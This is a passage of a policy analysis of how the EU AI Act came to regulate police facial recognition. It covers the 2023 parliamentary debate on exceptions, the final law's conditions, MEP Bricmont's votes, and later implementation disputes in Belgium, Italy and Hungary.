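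This case is stronger than its opponents generally acknowledged. When the police look for one child, the watchlist contains one face, or two if they also have a photograph of the abductor. At the hypothetical error rate used earlier, one false match in a million comparisons, a station with 50,000 passers-by a day would produce one false alert every twenty days with one face on the list, compared with about 500 a day with 10,000 faces. Such a search could also be brief. Pilar del Castillo, a Spanish member of the EPP, wanted to require both a judge's authorisation and a time limit.

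Javier Zarzalejos, another Spanish member of the group, complained that opponents brought up China to silence the debate, when the EPP was proposing specific exceptions in countries governed by the rule of law. Andreas Schwab, a German member, added that countries with a history of terrorism had their own reasons for wanting exceptions. Supporters of a ban without exceptions ought to accept that a camera might some day have saved someone.

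Lenaers's figure shows only that speed matters. It concerns children who died, a small fraction of those who go missing, and does not show how often face recognition would have found them in time. Police first have to learn of the abduction, obtain a photograph and get permission, and then the child has to pass a camera that can see their face. Benifei pointed out that the technology had particular problems with accuracy for children. A three-hour limit also brings back the objection about permanent infrastructure.

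The EPP's speakers described the exceptions slightly differently. Schwab mentioned two, for missing children and terrorism. Geoffroy Didier, a French member, included a third, the arrest of people for offences punishable by at least three years in prison. The third is much harder to defend as an emergency measure. Breyer replied that courts are looking for thousands of people at any time, so the police would always have a reason to keep the cameras running. This is a persuasive objection to the third exception, but an exception for confirmed abductions could be used much more rarely if it excluded ordinary missing-person reports, many of which concern runaways.

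Breyer also told Parliament that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack. He gave no evidence for this sweeping claim, and a lack of successes would not be very surprising when most European deployments were still local trials. Vitanov argued that criminals would find ways to hide. He cited a Pentagon test in which soldiers evaded an AI system by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes, but that system was meant to detect human bodies rather than identify individuals. His argument also doesn't apply to searches for abducted children, who are not trying to avoid the camera.

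Lagodinsky made a better argument from Russia, where the police had used face recognition to identify people in the metro and arrest them for political reasons. He stressed that the authorities there had also acted under criminal law. A requirement for a legal basis therefore protects people only as long as the laws and courts are decent. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group, asked members to imagine the worst politician in their own country controlling the system. Zarzalejos was right that the EU is not Russia, but he had no answer to Kolaja's reply, which concerned future governments.

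Benifei made the more practical argument that the committees' text already let the police act in the worst cases, by using post RBI (identifying people in recorded footage) with a judge's approval. This would have helped with many investigations, but it may not have helped to find a child abducted an hour earlier. The Commission's definition of real-time identification included short delays, so that the police could not evade the rules by waiting a few minutes, and a search of very recent footage might therefore have fallen under the complete ban.

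### The plenary vote and Bricmont's part in it

The EPP's tactics also caused some ill feeling. The group had obtained the exception for post RBI in the negotiations, so its new amendments surprised other members, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether it was right to stab his own negotiator in the back. Schwab answered that the EPP had been open about its position from the start and had also asked for a separate vote in committee. The separate vote on 11 May supports his answer, but members who thought they had a deal had some reason to be annoyed.

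Parliament voted on the AI Act on 14 June 2023. Members voted first on the disputed passages, and HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists ten separate votes on Article 5 alone. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reported that the attempt to let police use real-time identification failed. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) found no changes from the committees' version. Parliament then approved the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

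That majority was much larger than the support for the ban. The four groups that had opposed police exceptions had only about 360 seats, so well over a hundred of the 499 votes must have come from other members. Many of them presumably wanted rules for ChatGPT and other AI systems and were willing to accept a ban they disliked, at least until the talks with the governments. The text needed only a majority of the votes cast, according to Parliament's minutes.

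Given her vote in committee, Bricmont probably supported the mandate that day, but the totals do not show how she voted on it or on the EPP's amendments. She did not speak in the debate or submit a written statement. Five members of her group spoke: van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky, Breyer, Alexandra Geese and Kolaja, who spoke for the culture committee. The group's press release quotes only its two negotiators. Greens/EFA's *Debriefing of the June 2023 plenary session* (2023) links to a social media post by Bricmont, but under the item on Pegasus, which Parliament dealt with in the same week.

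Her silence is only weak evidence of how much she cared about the ban, because speaking time in Parliament is short and groups tend to give it to the members who worked on the file. But as far as the public debate shows, other people made the arguments that carried the ban through Parliament. Agence Europe reported that the first trilogue began the same evening.

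## What the final law permits and how it has been applied since 2023

Parliament failed to secure its complete ban on real-time RBI in the talks with the governments. Hahn had warned in 2022 that only Germany opposed the technology. By November 2023 negotiators were considering exceptions for the police in return for other prohibitions, including one on scraping faces from the internet, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The last trilogue, that December, lasted 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024), and ended in roughly that deal.

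Some of the pressure may have come from the French government. In *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a question to the government, the left-wing deputy Ugo Bernalicis cited a report by the investigative outlet Disclose that France had secretly lobbied in 2023 to allow real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces. This is an opponent's second-hand account, though it is consistent with the final law.

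The deal became Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act as it now stands.

| Practice | Parliament's mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces | Ban for all users | Ban for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
| Post RBI | Ban, except for serious crimes with a court's permission | Legal under high-risk rules; police may use it for any criminal offence |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
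| Biometric categorisation | Ban for sensitive characteristics, including gender | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for some police work |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban on using it to build face databases | The same ban |

The exceptions for real-time RBI resemble the three the Commission proposed in 2021, and the one for imminent threats and terrorist attacks changed little. Police may also use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to find suspects in 16 kinds of crime if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Commission had proposed 32 kinds of crime and a three-year threshold, and its list included fraud, which the final one omits. But the exception for missing children grew to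 cover any missing person, including an adult who has simply left home.

Private users escaped the ban altogether. A supermarket looking for shoplifters faces no specific prohibition, only more general rules such as the GDPR.

The rules on recorded footage changed even more. Police normally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting a search. They don't need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time, if they rely on verifiable facts linked to the offence. A detective with a burglar's face from a shop's security video could therefore run it through a police database without authorisation. Police still may not run searches that have no link to an offence, the threat of one or a missing person.

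The law allows border guards to use emotion recognition under its high-risk rules, so it would not stop another project like iBorderCtrl. It also still allows advertising screens that infer whether a viewer is a man or a woman.

### One police request

Suppose the police expect a murder suspect to pass through a railway station on a Friday evening, and they want to use the station's cameras to look for him. *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, contains the conditions they would have to meet.

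Police can get approval for such searches only if their country has already passed a law permitting them. Article 5(5) lets each member state allow all three purposes, some of them or none, and requires any such law to specify which offences qualify.

If national law allows live facial recognition in public places, the police must first assess how the system would affect fundamental rights, including who is likely to pass the cameras, what could go wrong and who will supervise. They must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. Then they apply to a judge or an independent administrative authority, who must weigh the harm likely to occur without the system against the consequences for everyone concerned, including commuters. The approval can cover only what is strictly necessary in time, place and people, which could presumably mean searching for one person at one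 station on one evening.

If the man's train arrives in twenty minutes, the police can start at once, request authorisation within 24 hours and register the system later. This largely answers Lenaers's objection that abducted children cannot wait for paperwork. However, the law does not let police postpone the impact assessment, so those who want to be ready for an emergency need to buy and assess a system beforehand, as opponents of exceptions had predicted.

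If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Deletion protects the commuters, but it does little for someone officers have already stopped by mistake. The police may not base a decision that harms a person legally on the software's output alone. Von der Leyen had also promised a check by two people, but the final law lets member states that consider this disproportionate exempt the police from it.

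The police must report each use to the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The public gets only yearly totals from the Commission, so a commuter whose face the cameras scanned would probably never find out.

### Bricmont's vote and the verdicts on the deal

Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Parliament's roll call lists Bricmont among the 58 members of her group who voted in favour. Lamberts and Vandendriessche, the other two Belgians who had signed the 2021 letter, also voted in favour. Six members of the group voted against: Breyer, Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa, all from Pirate parties, and the French members Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême.

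Members voted once on the whole agreement, so they could not reject the police exceptions without rejecting the rest of the law. Bricmont's vote shows that she, like most of her group, preferred this law to rejecting the deal. She is not known to have explained her vote, and she may have thought the exceptions a reasonable compromise or a bad one.

Her group's negotiators defended the result the same day. In a press release from Greens/EFA (2024), Lagodinsky conceded that the protections against face recognition "could have been more robust" but said that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. A comparison with the 2021 proposal mostly supports him. The offence list is half as long, police need authorisation for many searches of recorded footage, and the bans on scraping and on emotion recognition at work and in education are new. Melchior wrote that the negotiators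 had closed the loopholes, so that police needed a mandate before tracking anyone. This overstates the protection, because the law includes an urgency procedure and an exemption for a first identification.

Before the vote on the agreement, Patrick Breyer objected in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that it would let police search recorded footage over petty offences, although Parliament had announced a limit to serious ones. He warned that cities might use this to drive out homeless people for trespassing or to prosecute graffiti sprayers. He was right about the text, which requires a criminal offence but does not set a minimum severity.

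Breyer's warning about live cameras is less convincing. He argued that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, so a government could justify permanent scanning of any public space. With 6,000 faces on the watchlist and one false match in a million comparisons, the rate assumed earlier, a station with 50,000 passers-by would produce about 300 false alerts a day. A judge who took the limits on time, place and people seriously could hardly approve such scanning. Breyer's scenario requires a compliant judge or administrative authority, which is conceivable in some member states.

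In Amnesty International's *EU*, a response to the December deal, Mher Hakobyan argued that no safeguards could prevent the harm and that only an outright ban would. He pointed to Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. None of these places has rules like the AI Act's, so the research is better evidence of what the technology does without such safeguards than of whether they would work. Hakobyan also criticised lawmakers for letting European companies export systems that would be illegal in the EU.

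The coordinators of Reclaim Your Face were also disappointed, but they saw some use in the law. Ella Jakubowska's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (EDRi, 2024) called the bans "full of holes" and a step towards legalising live face recognition, which no EU country had previously explicitly allowed. It also noted that campaigners could now fight the loopholes country by country, since each state has to pass its own law. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (2024), AlgorithmWatch's Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi also looked to the member states to close the loopholes.

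### Cameras outside schools

Bricmont returned to the subject eight months after the vote, when she and sixteen other members sent the Commission a written question. Their question, *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024), asked about RBI cameras that stand outside schools and record both passers-by and people entering. The first six signatories were Slovak liberals, so a Slovak plan may have prompted the question, though it names no country. Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky also signed. Bricmont's name comes thirteenth, which again suggests that she supported other members' initiative.

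The members asked the Commission whether the area around a school is a publicly accessible space, how it would stop governments from evading the ban by invoking national security, and whether national security could justify using RBI to detect people behaving "unusually or suspiciously" near children. The Commission is not known to have answered, but the Act and the later guidelines partly address these questions.

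A pavement outside a school gate is open to anyone, so it is publicly accessible even if the classrooms are not. The national security exemption covers only systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. If the police also used the cameras to look for an ordinary suspect, the Act would apply to that search. But a national security agency could run the system itself, and the Act's authorities would then have no power to inspect it.

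The ban on real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) leaves a gap for software that monitors behaviour without identifying people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, on the Commission's reading, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met: the system performs remote biometric identification, it does so in real time, the space is publicly accessible, and the purpose is law enforcement. Software that flags a man for loitering without trying to identify him does not meet the first condition. Karlsruhe's abandoned cameras for detecting unusual behaviour would probably have fallen outside this ban for the same reason.

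### The bans take effect

The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a 135-page document dated two days later, is not binding. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply that August. A company that breaks the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, which weakens a ban aimed at the police.

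An early test came in spring 2025, when Hungary's parliament restricted LGBTQ demonstrations and extended the use of face recognition to identify people who took part. Benifei told Euronews (2025) that this was illegal under the AI Act, because police could not use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters unless those protesters were linked to serious crimes. But according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, a Commission spokesperson said that whether the plan was legal would depend on whether the police identified people live or afterwards.

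The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to join the march, because they can still be fined a week later. Parliament's mandate would have prohibited both methods in this case. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) records that three civil liberties groups were still asking the Commission to act in October 2025, this time to protect a Pride march in Pécs.

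In 2026, the AI Omnibus, a package that the Commission presented as simplification, amended the law to prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*. There is no sign that it altered the bans on biometric systems. EDRi complained that lawmakers had added new bans while emotion recognition used against migrants remained a problem.

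The package may matter more for recorded footage. The authorisation rule for post RBI is one of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission had proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) judged that the version Parliament adopted in June had mainly given Brussels more time. If the authorisation rule is delayed, police searches of recorded footage will stay under national law and data protection law for longer.

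### Belgium and Italy use the exceptions

In Belgium, Bricmont's home country, Paul Van Tigchelt, a Flemish liberal who had been justice minister since 2023, introduced a bill on 17 December 2024 to let the police use real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). In *insérant un nouvel article dans le Code d'instruction criminelle*, Van Tigchelt (2024) presented the bill as a way of implementing Article 5(5) and kept its wording as close as possible to the Act's. Such a law could give the Brussels Airport police a legal basis for using the sort of system they acquired in 2017. It is not known whether the bill has progressed.

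The bill is good evidence for the campaigners' old warning that regulation would make the practice easier to legalise, because its author used the EU text as a template. But Van Tigchelt also blamed strong pressure from privacy advocates in the European Parliament for a text that was "assez restrictif" (fairly restrictive) for public authorities. He added that telecoms officials had prepared the governments' position and justice and interior officials had joined only later. Without the AI Act, Belgium could have written a looser law, though still subject to data protection rules and the courts.

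Rosamunde Van Brakel, a Belgian researcher, argued in the newspaper De Standaard that Belgium had not yet had a serious debate about this, and she shared the campaigners' worry about permanent infrastructure. Bricmont is not known to have joined such a debate or made any public statement on RBI in 2025 or 2026. She also spoke about online child sexual abuse on the day of her Predator speech in March 2026, according to her European Parliament page.

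In July 2026, Italy's parliament was considering a draft decree that would widen police use of face recognition (Posci, *Riconoscimento facciale, come cambiano i controlli di polizia*, 2026). On 30 July a Commission spokesperson said there was "a clear ban" on using face recognition in publicly accessible spaces and that the EU did not want AI to track people's daily movements. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026), government sources replied that Italy would keep respecting the AI Act. The EU affairs committee of the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote on the draft, a delay that Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) attributed to criticism from the opposition.

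The spokesperson's phrase left out the three exceptions, which Magenta (2026) listed in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*. A decree that stayed within them would be legal, so the warning did not rule out an Italian system. Two months later, on 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that one was running and that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring the risks to privacy.

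It is unclear whether the decree had passed by then, or in what form. The law Parliament approved in March 2024 allows Italy to search for a named suspect or victim, within a limited time and place, if a judge or independent authority approves each search. Running cameras all day against a general list of wanted people would be illegal. The Commission could then take Italy to the Court of Justice, though such cases usually take years.
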